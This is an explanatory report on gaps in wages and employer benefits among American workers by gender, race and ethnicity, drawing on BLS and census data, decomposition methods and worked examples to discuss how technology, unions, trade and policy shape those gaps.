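# Inequality in Pay and Benefits among American Workers by Gender, Race and Ethnicity, and What It Shows about Who Gains from Technological Change

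## Pay, benefits and the measurement of gaps between groups

American employers pay their workers partly in wages and partly in benefits such as health insurance, pensions and paid leave. Total compensation, which is wages plus what the employer pays for benefits, averaged $49.46 per hour worked in June 2026, with $33.85 in wages and $15.61 in benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). Research on pay gaps between women and men, and among white, Black and Hispanic workers, has mostly dealt with wages, which are easier to measure. Kristal, Cohen and Navot (2018), in *Benefit Inequality among American Workers by Gender, Race, and Ethnicity, 1982–2015*, estimated that benefit gaps were wider than wage gaps by race and ethnicity but narrower by gender. This difference matters for judging who gains from technological change,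 because technology that changes which jobs employers need also changes who gets the benefits that come with those jobs.

Suppose two workers each earn $25 an hour and work 1,960 hours in a year, for $49,000. The first also has family health insurance, three weeks of paid leave and an employer retirement contribution worth 5 percent of pay. The second has none of these. *Job-Based Health Plan Costs Rise, With Little Relief in Sight* (Appleby 2026) reports results from an annual survey by KFF, a health information nonprofit. The average family premium in 2026 was $28,303, of which the worker paid $7,471 and the employer about $20,800. The leave adds $3,000 and the retirement contribution $2,600, so the first worker's compensation comes to roughly $75,400. The second worker receives 65 percent as much, but a comparison of hourly wages would show no gap. A family plan makes the difference unusually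 large. For single coverage, the total premium, including the worker's share, averaged $9,325 in 2025.

### Why benefits come through the employer

The United States has no universal public health insurance for working-age adults, so a job without a health plan can leave a worker uninsured. Private insurance is the main source of coverage for people who are not elderly, poor or disabled, and most of it comes through a job. About 165.6 million people under 65, or 60 percent, had employer coverage in March 2025, according to KFF's *Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance 101*. Using a federal health survey, Briones and Cohen (2026) found in *Health Insurance Coverage* that 21.7 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had public coverage in the first half of 2026 and 12.6 percent had no insurance.

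Many Americans get health insurance through their employers, partly because a workforce is safer to insure than people who buy coverage individually. People in poor health want insurance most, so an insurer that sells to individuals risks ending up with mainly expensive customers. A workforce carries less of this risk because most people choose a job for the work rather than for the insurance. A large workforce also has more predictable costs than a small one. In 2025, 97 percent of firms with at least 200 workers offered health benefits, compared with 51 percent of firms with 10 to 24.

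The other reason is tax. In 1942 a decision by the War Labor Board, the federal agency that controlled wages during the war, allowed employers to compete for workers with fringe benefits. Congress wrote the tax exclusion for employer health insurance into the tax code in 1954. KFF gives the example of an employee on $100,000 who faces a 22 percent income tax rate and a combined payroll tax of 15.3 percent. A dollar from the employer buys this employee either a dollar of insurance or just under 63 cents of wages after tax. At those rates, a $20,000 policy would take almost $32,000 of extra taxed pay. (KFF's own figure is $27,460, but that comes from adding 37.3 percent to the price of the policy, when the sum calls for dividing the price by the 62.7 cents left from each dollar.)

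The income-tax saving on each dollar of insurance rises with pay, from 10 cents for a worker with very low wages to as much as 37 cents for the highest paid. The payroll-tax saving per dollar of insurance stays the same until wages reach the Social Security limit. The income-tax exclusion for employer health benefits will cost the Treasury $296 billion in 2026, and the one for 401(k) and similar retirement plans will cost $156 billion, according to the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2026).

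### The parts of total compensation

The law requires employers to contribute to Social Security, Medicare, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, which covers injuries on the job. Other benefits, chiefly health insurance, pensions and paid leave, are voluntary. Gaps in benefits between groups arise mainly from the voluntary ones, since one employer may offer a full package and another nothing.

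Health insurance is no longer an entirely voluntary benefit for employers to provide. Under the Affordable Care Act, employers with the equivalent of at least 50 full-time workers must offer adequate coverage or risk a penalty, which in 2025 was $2,900 for each full-time employee after the first 30. A firm can still choose to pay the penalty, which is well below the price of an average plan.

The table shows average costs in March 2026 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).

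| Part of compensation | Dollars per hour worked | Percent of total |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 33.72 | 68.4 |
| Insurance (almost all of it health) | 4.18 | 8.5 |
| Paid leave | 3.72 | 7.5 |
| Retirement and savings | 2.56 | 5.2 |
| Supplemental pay (bonuses, overtime, shift pay) | 1.74 | 3.5 |
| Legally required benefits | 3.39 | 6.9 |
| Total | 49.32 | 100.0 |

Kristal and colleagues found that voluntary benefits rose from 20 percent of total compensation in 1982 to 25 percent in 2015, while all benefits together rose from 28 to 32 percent. Legally required benefits did not contribute to the increase. The long rise seems to have stopped since then. In March 2026 the voluntary share was still about 25 percent, or 24 percent excluding overtime and shift pay, which the 1982–2015 figures also exclude. All benefits made up 31.6 percent of compensation in both March and June 2026.

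Anyone who extends these series will need to account for changes in definitions. The Bureau will drop workers' compensation from the survey beginning with the data for December 2026. On the March figures, that would lower the benefit share from 31.6 to 31.0 percent without changing anybody's pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Keeping a Competitive Benefits Package* reports that the survey also stopped collecting the cost of paid family leave in June 2008. If women receive more of that leave than men, the survey overstates women's disadvantage in benefits.

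### Coverage, cost, ratios and log points

A group's coverage is the share of its workers who get a given benefit from their employer, whatever the benefit costs. Suppose groups A and B have 50 workers each, and 30 workers in A and 24 in B have health insurance from their employer. Coverage is then 60 percent in A and 48 percent in B. The gap is 12 percentage points. Expressed as a ratio, B's coverage is 80 percent of A's.

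A worker without coverage in this sense may still have insurance. According to KFF, 13.6 percent of workers eligible for a plan at their own job in March 2025 were covered as dependents on someone else's job-based plan.

Benefit cost is what the employer spends on a worker's benefits, per hour or per week. If employers spend $5 an hour on each covered worker in A and $4 on each covered worker in B, the average across all workers, including those with no insurance, is $3.00 an hour in A and $1.92 in B. Employers then spend 64 cents per worker in B for each dollar in A. This gap is much wider than the gap in coverage because B's workers are less likely to have a plan and their plans are cheaper. The ratio also depends on whether cost is measured by the hour or the week. If two groups each receive $3 an hour in benefits but one works 40 hours a week and the other 36, the second group receives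 the same amount per hour as the first but only 90 cents on the dollar per week.

The cost of benefits is an imperfect measure of what a worker gets. An employer with an older or sicker workforce pays more for the same plan. Family premiums also rose 5 percent in 2026, so the cost of a worker's benefits can go up while the plan stays the same.

How much does a benefit gap add to a wage gap? If wages make up a share *s* of group A's compensation, then

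total compensation ratio = *s* × wage ratio + (1 − *s*) × benefit ratio.

With *s* at 0.75, a wage ratio of 80 cents and a benefit ratio of 64 cents, the ratio for total compensation is 76 cents. This is only 4 cents below the wage ratio, despite the wide benefit gap, because wages are three-quarters of compensation. Wage gaps are a fair first approximation to compensation gaps, but they always understate the gap for a group whose benefit ratio is lower than its wage ratio, and they miss changes that happen only in benefits.

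Researchers often state proportional gaps in log points, using the natural logarithm of the ratio of one group's amount to the other's. For small gaps, 0.01 log points is about 1 percent. For example, wages of $20.20 and $20.00 differ by 1 percent, or 0.00995 log points. This approximation is inaccurate for larger gaps. If group B earns 80 cents for every dollar group A earns, the gap is 0.223 log points, but B earns 20 percent less than A, and A earns 25 percent more than B.

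Logs are useful because they turn multiplication into addition. In the insurance example, B's coverage and cost per covered worker are each 0.80 of A's. Each difference contributes 0.223 log points, for a total gap of 0.446, which corresponds to 64 cents. A researcher can therefore say that half of the benefit gap comes from lower coverage and half from cheaper plans. Taking the exponential converts a log gap back to an ordinary ratio. Monaco and Pierce (2015), in *Compensation inequality*, report a log ratio of 1.60 between wages near the top and near the bottom, which means the higher wage is 4.95 times the lower.

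### Two surveys, each with half the information

The best source on what benefits cost is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer cost survey, formally Employer Costs for Employee Compensation (ECEC). The March 2026 figures rest on about 28,500 observations of jobs at some 6,700 private workplaces and another 7,300 observations in state and local government. At each private workplace the Bureau typically picks four to eight jobs, as Monaco and Pierce explain, and the chance of picking a job is proportional to the number of people in it. In a plant with 120 assemblers and 10 accountants, the assemblers' job is 12 times as likely to enter the sample as the accountants'. The employer then reports wages and the cost of each benefit for each selected job.

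The resulting record might show that assemblers at the plant earn $25 an hour and receive $4 in health insurance, but not how many of them are women, Black or Hispanic. The survey also leaves out the federal government, agriculture, private households and the self-employed, so estimates that rely on it cannot represent those workers.

Researchers get data on the workers themselves from a household survey, the Current Population Survey, and its annual supplement (CPS-ASEC), which is also the source for the Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The supplement records people's sex, race, ethnicity and earnings, and whether they had a pension plan or health insurance through an employer in the previous year. It has little information on what benefits cost employers. Since 1992 its files have included an estimate of the employer's contribution to health insurance,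 but nothing comparable for pensions or paid leave.

The employer survey describes jobs and the household survey describes people, so researchers cannot look up a household respondent's benefits directly. They have to link the surveys through characteristics that both record, such as wage level and industry. Kristal and colleagues divided workers into wage deciles, which are ten equal-sized groups ranked by hourly wage. They then assigned each person in the household survey the average benefits for their decile, broad industry and year. If employers in one such combination spend 30 cents on voluntary benefits for every dollar of wages, a worker there who earns $800 a week is estimated to receive $240 a week in voluntary benefits.

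The estimate is $240 for every worker in that cell, whether a man or a woman, white or Black, so this method cannot detect whether employers give men in the cell better plans than women. It captures only the effect of groups having different wages and working in different industries.

### How technology can change a gap between groups

Because groups hold different jobs, technology can also widen or narrow the gap between them without any employer treating any group differently. Jobs are made up of tasks, and new technology takes over some tasks and makes others more valuable. Routine-intensive occupations, such as clerical or production work, consist largely of standardized tasks that computers or machines can take over. Computers have tended to raise the value of abstract tasks, which are analysis, planning and direction. As employers need fewer clerks and more analysts, the difference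 in pay and benefits between the two jobs grows, whoever holds them.

The table shows an invented example with two jobs, one of them routine. Everyone in the same job receives the same pay. Half of group A does the routine job, compared with four-fifths of group B.

| | Before: wage / benefits per hour | After: wage / benefits per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Routine job | $20 / $5 | $18 / $4 |
| Abstract job | $40 / $16 | $46 / $20 |
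| Average, group A | $30.00 / $10.50 | $32.00 / $12.00 |
| Average, group B | $24.00 / $7.20 | $23.60 / $7.20 |
| B's amount for each dollar of A's | 80 cents / 69 cents | 74 cents / 60 cents |

Both gaps widen in this example, and the benefit gap widens more because benefits change by a larger proportion than wages do. Kristal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to education. Hispanic workers have less schooling on average than white workers, so when the extra pay for a college degree rises, the ethnic wage gap grows even if schooling and employers' behavior don't change.

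Movement between jobs can reverse the result. If two-fifths of group B had reached the abstract job by the end, its average wage would be $29.20 and its ratio 91 cents, even though routine pay fell. Workers who move to lower-paid jobs can lose a larger share of their benefits than of their wages. In March 2026, average wages were 23 percent lower in service occupations than in office and administrative support, and average benefits were 40 percent lower, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These averages compare different people, so they are only a rough guide to what a clerk would lose by moving to service work.

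Discrimination can still matter. Unequal schooling or biased hiring may be why a group holds so many routine jobs, and a fall in demand for routine work then makes that earlier inequality more harmful to the group. A drop in pay for production workers could also have causes other than machines. Weaker unions would have a similar effect, and would probably affect benefits even more, since unions raise the odds of having benefits by more than they raise wages. To separate these causes, researchers need to know what tasks a job involves or which workplaces bought the machines, and neither survey records that.

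## Earnings records since 1940

The estimates of benefits by gender and race begin in 1982, but the census has recorded Americans' earnings since 1940. Black workers gained on white workers from 1940 until the 1970s. Black men then stopped gaining on white men, and Black women lost some of the ground they had gained on white women. Women as a whole made their fastest gains on men in the 1980s, just after the racial gap among men stopped closing. Any explanation of pay gaps based on the spread of computers has to account for both women's gains and the end of Black men's progress.

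*Racial Inequality in the Labor Market* (Bayer, Charles and Derenoncourt, 2025) uses census records and the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey to track the annual earnings of adults aged 25 to 54 from 1940 to 2022. The figures exclude employer benefits.

### Level gaps and rank gaps

A level gap is the difference in earnings between people at the same percentile of their own groups, such as the median Black man and the median white man. A rank gap is the difference between a person's percentile in his own group and the percentile where his earnings would place him in the other group. If the median Black man earns as much as a white man at the 29th percentile, the rank gap at the median is 21 percentile points, because he would be at the 50th if there were no racial difference in earnings.

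The two measures can move differently, as in this invented example.

| Percentile of white men | Earnings at the start | Earnings at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| 30th | $34,000 | $36,000 |
| 50th | $50,000 | $60,000 |

At the start of the period, the median Black man earns $30,000, which puts him at the 25th percentile of white men. By the end, he earns $36,000 and is at the 30th percentile. Despite his higher rank, he still earns 60 cents for each dollar the median white man earns, because earnings have become more unequal overall.

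Bayer and Charles (2018) devised a way to separate these two movements, and Bayer and colleagues extended it to 2022. Distributional change is the effect of the whole ladder stretching or compressing while everyone keeps the same rank. Positional change is the effect of a group moving up or down the ladder. In words:

change in the level gap = (earnings growth at the Black worker's old rank − earnings growth at the white worker's rank) + (end-year earnings at the Black worker's new rank − end-year earnings at his old rank).

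The first bracket is the distributional part and the second is the positional part. In symbols, let W₀(p) and W₁(p) be the logarithm of earnings at percentile p of white men at the start and the end. A Black man at percentile q of Black men has the earnings of a white man at percentile r₀ at the start and r₁ at the end. Then

change = {[W₁(r₀) − W₀(r₀)] − [W₁(q) − W₀(q)]} + [W₁(r₁) − W₁(r₀)].

In the example, q is 50, r₀ is 25 and r₁ is 30. Earnings grew by 0.095 log points at the 25th percentile and 0.182 at the 50th, so the distributional part is −0.087. Moving from the 25th to the 30th percentile raises earnings from $33,000 to $36,000, which adds 0.087 and cancels the distributional part. If the median Black man had stayed at the 25th percentile, he would have ended with 55 cents on the dollar.

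Juhn, Murphy and Pierce had earlier made a similar division, but only of the part of a pay gap that schooling and experience don't explain. Here the division applies to the whole gap, so a rise in rank could come from better schooling, less discrimination or both.

### Black and white men

The median Black man earned about 37 cents for each dollar the median white man earned in 1940, about 51 cents in 1960 and about 60 cents in 1970. Yet his rank in the white male earnings distribution fell at first, from the 23rd percentile in 1940 to the 18th in 1960. His relative earnings still rose because pay at the bottom was quickly catching up with pay in the middle. Bayer and Charles found that changes in the overall distribution of earnings accounted for nearly all of the narrowing at the median between 1940 and 1970.

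Black men rose fastest in the earnings ranks in the 1960s and 1970s, the decades in which accounts of Black–white convergence usually place the fastest progress. By 1980 the median Black man had reached the 26th percentile of white men's earnings. Between 1960 and 1980, the 90th percentile of Black men rose from the 53rd percentile of white men to the 72nd. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had banned employment discrimination, and Black workers were entering universities and professions that had excluded them. But the earnings gap between the median Black man and the median white man narrowed about as fast per decade between 1940 and 1960 as in the 1960s, and it hardly changed in the 1970s.

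The table gives Bayer and colleagues' results for later decades, in log points. A minus sign means that Black men fell further behind.

| | 1980–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2022 | 1980–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median: distributional | −0.087 | −0.022 | −0.293 | +0.159 | −0.215 |
| Median: positional | +0.027 | +0.047 | +0.128 | +0.024 | +0.198 |
| Median: total | −0.060 | +0.025 | −0.165 | +0.182 | −0.018 |
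| 90th percentile: distributional | −0.063 | −0.074 | −0.048 | 0.000 | −0.199 |
| 90th percentile: positional | +0.004 | +0.055 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.103 |
| 90th percentile: total | −0.058 | −0.019 | −0.033 | +0.013 | −0.096 |

(The parts for the whole period differ a little from the sums of the decades, because a single calculation holds everyone at their 1980 rank throughout.)

The ratio of Black to white men's median earnings stalled because two large changes offset each other. The median Black man rose in rank, reaching the 29th percentile of white men by 2022, while the earnings distribution widened. The ratio was still about 60 cents on the dollar, but it would have fallen to about 48 cents if Black men had kept their 1980 ranks. At the 90th percentile of Black men's earnings, the rise from the 72nd to the 76th percentile of white men was too small to offset the widening, and the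 ratio fell from 70 cents to 64.

The stretching of the earnings distribution was most costly near the very top. Among college graduates at the 99th percentile, Black men were 1.0 percentile points behind white men in 1980 and 1.2 points behind in 2022. Because of that small difference in rank, they earned 13 percent less than white men in 1980 and 30 percent less in 2022.

### Counting people without work

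These results for men include those with no earnings, whom most published pay ratios leave out. Including them makes a large difference. Suppose 10 of every 100 white men and 25 of every 100 Black men have no earnings. The median white man is then the 40th lowest-paid of 90 workers, and the median Black man is the 25th lowest-paid of 75. Even if Black and white workers had the same distribution of pay, the median white man would be at its 44th percentile and the median Black man at its 33rd.

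Ratios for workers alone are higher. Wanamaker (2024), in *Black workers in the U.S. economy*, calculated that the median hourly wage of Black men stayed between 70 and 75 percent of white men's for nearly all of the past four decades. In 2023, the median was $20.50 for Black men and $27.99 for white men. The ratio for annual earnings, about 60 cents on the dollar, is lower partly because it includes men without jobs and partly because annual earnings also depend on weeks and hours worked.

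Employment among Black men without a college degree fell from 75 percent in 1980 to just over 55 percent in 2010–11, and the gap with similar white men grew from about 16 points to almost 20. Incarceration more than accounts for the growth in the gap. Bayer and colleagues found that the share of these Black men in prison or jail rose from 3.7 to 10.6 percent, while the white share rose from 0.9 to 2.2 percent. The monthly household survey does not capture this change because it excludes people in institutions, whom the census counts.

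Counting men without earnings in this way assumes that they would be near the bottom of the earnings distribution if they worked. This is plausible because men who lose work mostly come from low-paid jobs. The assumption is poor for women, since many who could have earned high pay stayed out of the labor market.

### Women

Among women with jobs, Black women's median earnings rose from less than 40 percent of white women's in 1940 to more than 97 percent in 1980. No earnings gap among men narrowed nearly as much. When women without earnings are included, Black women's median earnings in 1980 were higher than white women's, because a larger share of Black women worked.

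By 2022 white women were ahead on the same measure, which counts all women. Bayer and colleagues put the level gap at about 0.20 log points at the median and the 90th percentile, equivalent to earning 82 cents on the dollar. The rank gap was about 8 points at the median and 6 at the 90th percentile. All of these gaps are roughly 40 percent as large as those among men.

Much of the reversal came from a change in who worked. In 1980, 89 percent of Black women with college degrees had jobs, compared with 80 percent of white women with degrees. By 2022 the difference was less than three points, as white women with high earning potential had taken jobs. Wanamaker found a similar pattern in hourly wages. Black women's median fell from more than 90 percent of white women's in 1980 to 78 percent in 2015, then recovered to an average of 83 percent in 2021–2023. The change in who worked could have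 affected this series too, but it can't explain much of the remaining gap, because employment rates are now so close. Black women's real hourly pay rose 54 percent over the whole period, while white women's rose 71 percent.

There is no distributional and positional breakdown for women after 1980. The method can handle falling employment by assuming that the lowest-paid workers leave first, but it has no good way to predict what newcomers would have earned before they took jobs.

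Women's gains on men came later than Black workers' gains on white workers. Among people working full time all year, women earned about 60 cents for every dollar men earned in 1980 and about 72 cents in 1990, according to the Census Bureau. About half of the increase up to 2025 came in that decade. Women's weekly pay for full-time work rose from 62 cents per dollar of men's in early 1979 to a peak of 85 cents in the spring of 2023, according to USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?*. Women started low in the pay distribution, and the gap between high and low pay was widening in the 1980s, so they must have gained by moving up the distribution.

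### Hispanic, Asian and Native American workers

The census has asked directly about Hispanic origin only since 1970, so there is no comparable Hispanic series from 1940. Immigration has a much larger effect on the Hispanic–white gap than on the Black–white one. About half of Hispanic adults aged 25 to 54 are immigrants, a share that has barely changed since 1940, but Hispanic adults grew from 6 percent of all adults that age in 1980 to 20 percent in 2022. New immigrants tend to have low earnings, so their arrival can widen the average gap even when no one already in the country loses pay.

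Bayer and colleagues therefore report separate results for people born in the United States, among whom the gaps are considerably smaller. In 2022 the median US-born Hispanic man was about 12 percentile points behind the median white man, which is around 60 percent of the Black–white rank gap. For US-born Hispanic women the gap was about 6 points. In 1980 the census stopped asking where people's parents were born, so researchers can identify the grandchildren of immigrants only if those grandchildren call themselves Hispanic. If higher earners are less likely to do so, the measured gap is wider than the true one.

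The immigrant share of Black adults rose from 4 percent in 1980 to nearly 16 percent in 2022. Excluding immigrants makes Black men's rise in rank about 15 percent smaller but does not change the overall pattern.

Asian adults were only 0.2 percent of the age group in 1940, and three-quarters of Asian adults today are immigrants. Since 1980 the samples have been large enough to calculate rank gaps, which favor Asian workers. In recent years US-born Asian men have ranked about 4 to 6 points ahead of white men, and the median US-born Asian woman about 16 points ahead of the median white woman. Not all Asian workers share this advantage. In the third quarter of 2026, Asian women of all ages earned 32 percent more than white women, but among women aged 55 and over who worked full time, median pay was $1,079 a week for Asian women and $1,193 for white women.

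The data support very few conclusions about Native American workers' earnings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) omits American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders because the sample has too few of them. The census includes more, but changes in its racial categories, such as the option since 2000 to choose more than one race, make comparisons over long periods difficult.

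### Is distributional change technological change?

Computers raised the demand for educated workers, which widens the earnings distribution, and a smaller share of Black workers than of white workers have degrees. Bayer and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the stall, but they don't estimate how much, so the distributional part shouldn't be treated as a measure of technology's effect.

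Government and unions have greatly affected pay inequality. The National War Labor Board, whose 1942 decision encouraged fringe benefits, helped narrow pay gaps in the 1940s, as did strong demand for less-skilled workers. The minimum wage had a larger effect in the 1960s. The original federal minimum excluded agriculture, retail, services and state and local government, after Southern Democrats opposed covering industries that employed many Black workers. Congress extended it to much of this work in 1966.

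Derenoncourt and Montialoux (2021) compared the newly covered industries with others and found that the extension raised Black workers' wages by twice as much as white workers', with limited effects on employment. By their estimate, it accounted for about a fifth of the decline in the racial earnings gap. About 80 percent of its effect on the gap came from narrower pay differences within the newly covered industries, where Black workers had the lowest-paid jobs. The other 20 percent came from Black workers' larger share of those industries' workforce. A rule that applied to everyone thus had an unequal effect because earlier discrimination had shaped which jobs people held. Conversely, a minimum wage that lags behind other pay lets the gap between low and high earners widen again.

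Unions also narrow wage differences, and their decline has added to inequality. Farber and colleagues (2021), reviewed by Bayer and colleagues, found that in the second half of the twentieth century Black workers were more likely than white workers to belong to unions and got a larger pay increase from membership. The extra increase would count as positional, because it moves Black members past white workers who had the same earnings.

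Trade is a serious alternative to technology as an explanation for rising Black–white inequality in the 1970s and 1980s. Batistich and Bond (2023) attribute 78 to 96 percent of the increase at the median among men in that period to competition from Japanese imports. If that estimate is roughly right, computers account for little of that increase.

The timing of the losses also counts against a technological explanation. By far the largest distributional loss at the median, −0.293, came between 2000 and 2010, and more than half of it had been reversed by 2022. In 2010 the job market was close to its lowest point after the Great Recession. The median Black man earns about as much as a white man near the 29th percentile, where recessions do much more damage than at the 50th. Prison policy also affects the figure, to the extent that low-earning white men went to prison in greater numbers too.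 The losses at the 90th percentile look more like the result of a lasting change in demand, since they continued through three decades and did not reverse, though technology is only one possible reason why top pay pulled away.

Technology can also show up in the positional part. Suppose a Black machine operator and a white salesman have the same earnings, and a robot replaces only the operator. The operator falls in the earnings distribution, and the calculation records a positional loss. Task-based explanations of the stall use information on what people do at work, which is meant to capture such cases. The distributional figure could therefore be higher or lower than technology's full effect. It includes forces unrelated to technology, some of which offset one another, and it omits technology's different effects on Black and white workers with the same earnings.

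### Earnings ratios in 2026

The two official measures of women's pay relative to men's moved in opposite directions in 2025. Census figures reported in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber, 2026) show that women earned nearly 84 cents for each dollar men earned, up from less than 81 cents in 2024, as women's earnings rose 3.2 percent and men's fell slightly. The gap had widened in the previous two years, according to *Amid Rising Costs* (Center for American Progress, 2026). But the ratio of women's to men's weekly earnings fell from 82.7 to 82.1 cents on the dollar over the same year, according to the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026).

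The census ratio covers the annual earnings of people who worked full time all year, while the weekly ratio covers the usual pay of full-time employees, excluding the self-employed. The weekly figure for 2025 also lacks data for October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. The two series are moving in opposite directions, so neither is good evidence of a change in trend.

Quarterly figures vary even more. Women's weekly earnings rose from 80.6 percent of men's in the first quarter of 2026 to 82.0 percent in the second and 83.4 percent in the third. The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' third-quarter medians for full-time workers.

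| | Men, per week | Women, per week | Women's pay as percent of men's | Men's pay as percent of white men's | Women's pay as percent of white women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $1,394 | $1,137 | 81.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Black | $1,040 | $994 | 95.6 | 74.6 | 87.4 |
| Hispanic | $1,028 | $919 | 89.4 | 73.7 | 80.8 |
| Asian | $1,841 | $1,506 | 81.8 | 132.1 | 132.5 |

The gender gap is narrowest among Black workers mainly because Black men's pay is low. For every dollar white men earned, Black women earned 71 cents and Hispanic women 66 cents. The white figures include Hispanic people who identify as white, so they are not strictly comparable with the census results above, which separate the two groups.

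Black women's pay rose from 84.0 to 87.4 percent of white women's in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Black men's fell from 75.8 to 74.6 percent of white men's. The Bureau collects earnings from only a quarter of its monthly sample, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

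## Employer cost records: how unequal benefits are across jobs

Earnings records leave out benefits, which employers distribute much more unequally than wages. Monaco and Pierce's *Compensation inequality*, one of several studies based on the employer cost survey, reports that in 2014 private-sector workers near the 90th percentile of hourly wages earned five times as much as those near the 10th, while their employers spent 19 times as much on their voluntary benefits. The survey covers jobs rather than people, so it shows how benefits differ between well-paid and badly paid work, but not between women and men or between racial groups.

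### How the survey measures benefits

This survey has the best cost data because employers know what they pay insurers and pension funds. According to *Firms with Benefits?* (Ouimet and Tate 2023), the Bureau of Labor Statistics samples more jobs at large workplaces than at small ones and collects costs every quarter, typically for five years. The Bureau defines jobs narrowly, so full-time and part-time assemblers in the same plant count as two jobs, as do union and nonunion assemblers.

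The Bureau converts every cost to an amount per hour worked. Pierce (2007), in *Recent Trends in Compensation Inequality*, gives the example of a worker who receives $400 for a 40-hour week that includes two hours of paid vacation. The wage is $10 an hour, so the vacation costs the employer $20, or 53 cents for each of the 38 hours worked. For health insurance, the Bureau averages the employer's spending over everyone in the job, including workers without coverage.

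These averages leave out differences between people in the same job. That matters little for wages, since Pierce calculated that only 3 to 4 percent of the variance in log wages is within jobs. It probably matters more for health insurance, because one assembler may enroll a whole family while another declines the plan.

### Wage and compensation gaps, 1981–2014

Pierce's first study of these records, also titled *Compensation Inequality* (2001), found that inequality in compensation grew slightly faster than inequality in wages from 1981 to 1997. Employers' spending on paid leave, pensions and health insurance fell for low-wage workers and rose for high-wage workers. In an earlier version, Pierce traced the difference largely to falling health coverage in the lower half of the compensation distribution. Low-paid workers also lost paid leave, whose real cost at the 10th percentile fell by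 about half between 1982 and 1996.

Benefits widen a pay gap when they make up a larger share of compensation at the top than at the bottom. If *s* is the benefit share, wages *w* equal (1 − *s*) times compensation *c*, and the log gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is

ln(c₉₀/c₁₀) = ln(w₉₀/w₁₀) + ln[(1 − s₁₀)/(1 − s₉₀)].

In 2014, voluntary benefits made up about 8 percent of compensation, excluding legally required benefits, near the 10th percentile and 25 percent near the 90th. The last term is then ln(0.92/0.75), or 0.20 log points, which raises the ratio of top to bottom pay from 5.0 to 6.1.

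Pierce's later update splits this term among the different benefits. The table gives averages for 1994 to 2006 in log points.

| | Median against 10th percentile | 90th percentile against median | 90th against 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage gap | 0.652 | 0.772 | 1.424 |
| Paid leave | +0.041 | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Retirement plans | +0.025 | +0.027 | +0.052 |
| Health insurance | +0.036 | −0.027 | +0.008 |
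| Other voluntary benefits | +0.008 | +0.010 | +0.019 |
| Legally required benefits | −0.022 | −0.021 | −0.043 |
| Compensation gap | 0.738 | 0.775 | 1.513 |

(The parts differ slightly from the totals because the split is approximate.)

Nearly all of the extra inequality is in the lower half of the wage distribution. Health insurance widens the gap there because many low-paid jobs don't come with it. Most jobs above the median do, and health insurance narrows the gap among them because its cost rises more slowly than wages.

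Between 1994 and 2006, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by about the same amount in compensation (0.033 log points) as in wages (0.037). Hamermesh (2010), in *Comment on "Recent Trends in Compensation Inequality"*, nevertheless concluded that compensation inequality had grown faster than wage inequality over the previous quarter century, which suggests that most of the extra growth came before 1994. Health coverage among full-time, year-round workers fell from 70 percent in 1994 to 65 percent in 2005, by similar amounts at different wage levels, whereas earlier declines had been mainly in low-paid jobs. The share of jobs in which the employer paid for some health insurance hardly changed, so Pierce suspected that more workers were declining the plans they were offered.

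From 2007 to 2014, the ratio of top to bottom compensation rose from 5.6 to 6.1, and the growth came from the top. Near the 90th percentile, real wages rose by only 18 cents an hour, but employers' spending on health insurance rose by $1.13 an hour and on retirement plans by 77 cents. At the median, wages fell by 70 cents and health insurance costs rose by 32 cents. Near the 10th percentile, wages fell by 30 cents and benefits hardly changed from their already low level of about 75 cents an hour.

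Employers' pension costs can rise without workers getting better pensions. Hourly costs for defined benefit plans, which promise a set retirement income, rose about 50 percent between 2002 and 2006. Pierce thought this was probably because falling share prices had left the plans short of money. The 2008 crash may have similarly raised the 2014 figures.

Compensation rose most between 2007 and 2014 in occupations with many abstract tasks. Monaco and Pierce found significant increases at the 90th percentile of management, computer and mathematical work, and business and finance. Managers were the only group whose median compensation rose significantly. In office and administrative support, where much of the work is routine, the median fell from $21.04 to $20.53. This pattern fits the idea that computers raised the value of abstract tasks, but a deep recession came between the two dates, and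 the survey offers no way to separate the recession's effects from those of technology.

### Differences between employers

Two people in the same occupation can have very different benefits because they work for different employers. In *Workplace Compensation Practices and the Rise in Benefit Inequality*, Kristal, Cohen and Navot (2020) used the job-level records to compare inequality between workplaces with inequality inside them. They found that benefit inequality grew more than twice as fast as wage inequality between 1982 and 2015. According to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, inequality between workplaces was almost six times as high in benefits as in wages, while inequality inside workplaces was only slightly higher in benefits.

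This is compatible with Pierce's finding that compensation inequality grew only slightly faster than wage inequality, because Kristal and colleagues measured inequality in benefits alone, and benefits are a much smaller part of compensation than wages.

The method divides total variance into the variance of employers' averages and the average variance among jobs at the same employer. Suppose firm A pays its clerks $20 an hour plus $9 in benefits and its engineers $40 plus $11. Firm B pays its clerks $18 plus $2 and its supervisors $30 plus $4. If all four jobs have equal weight, differences between the firms account for 12 percent of the variance in wages and 92 percent of the variance in benefits. Firm A's clerks get $2 an hour more in wages than firm B's clerks, but $7 more in benefits.

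Ouimet and Tate found a less extreme version of this pattern in records for 2004 to 2014, which they matched to Census Bureau data on firms and their workers. Differences between firms accounted for 86 percent of the variance in both health and retirement benefits, 73 percent for paid leave and 59 percent for wages. Benefits still varied more between firms than wages did after they adjusted for average differences by state, industry or occupation. From 2004 to 2019, variance between employers rose 53 percent for health benefits and 50 percent for retirement benefits, but only 7 percent for wages.

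Unlike Kristal and colleagues, Ouimet and Tate left out part-time jobs, which often lack the benefits full-time workers at the same firm get. This is one reason they found less variation within firms. Job averages also hide the difference between a worker who enrolls in a health plan and a colleague who declines it. The 86 percent is therefore not the share of an individual worker's benefits that the firm determines, but it does show that a worker's benefits depend heavily on who else the employer hires and what it offers them.

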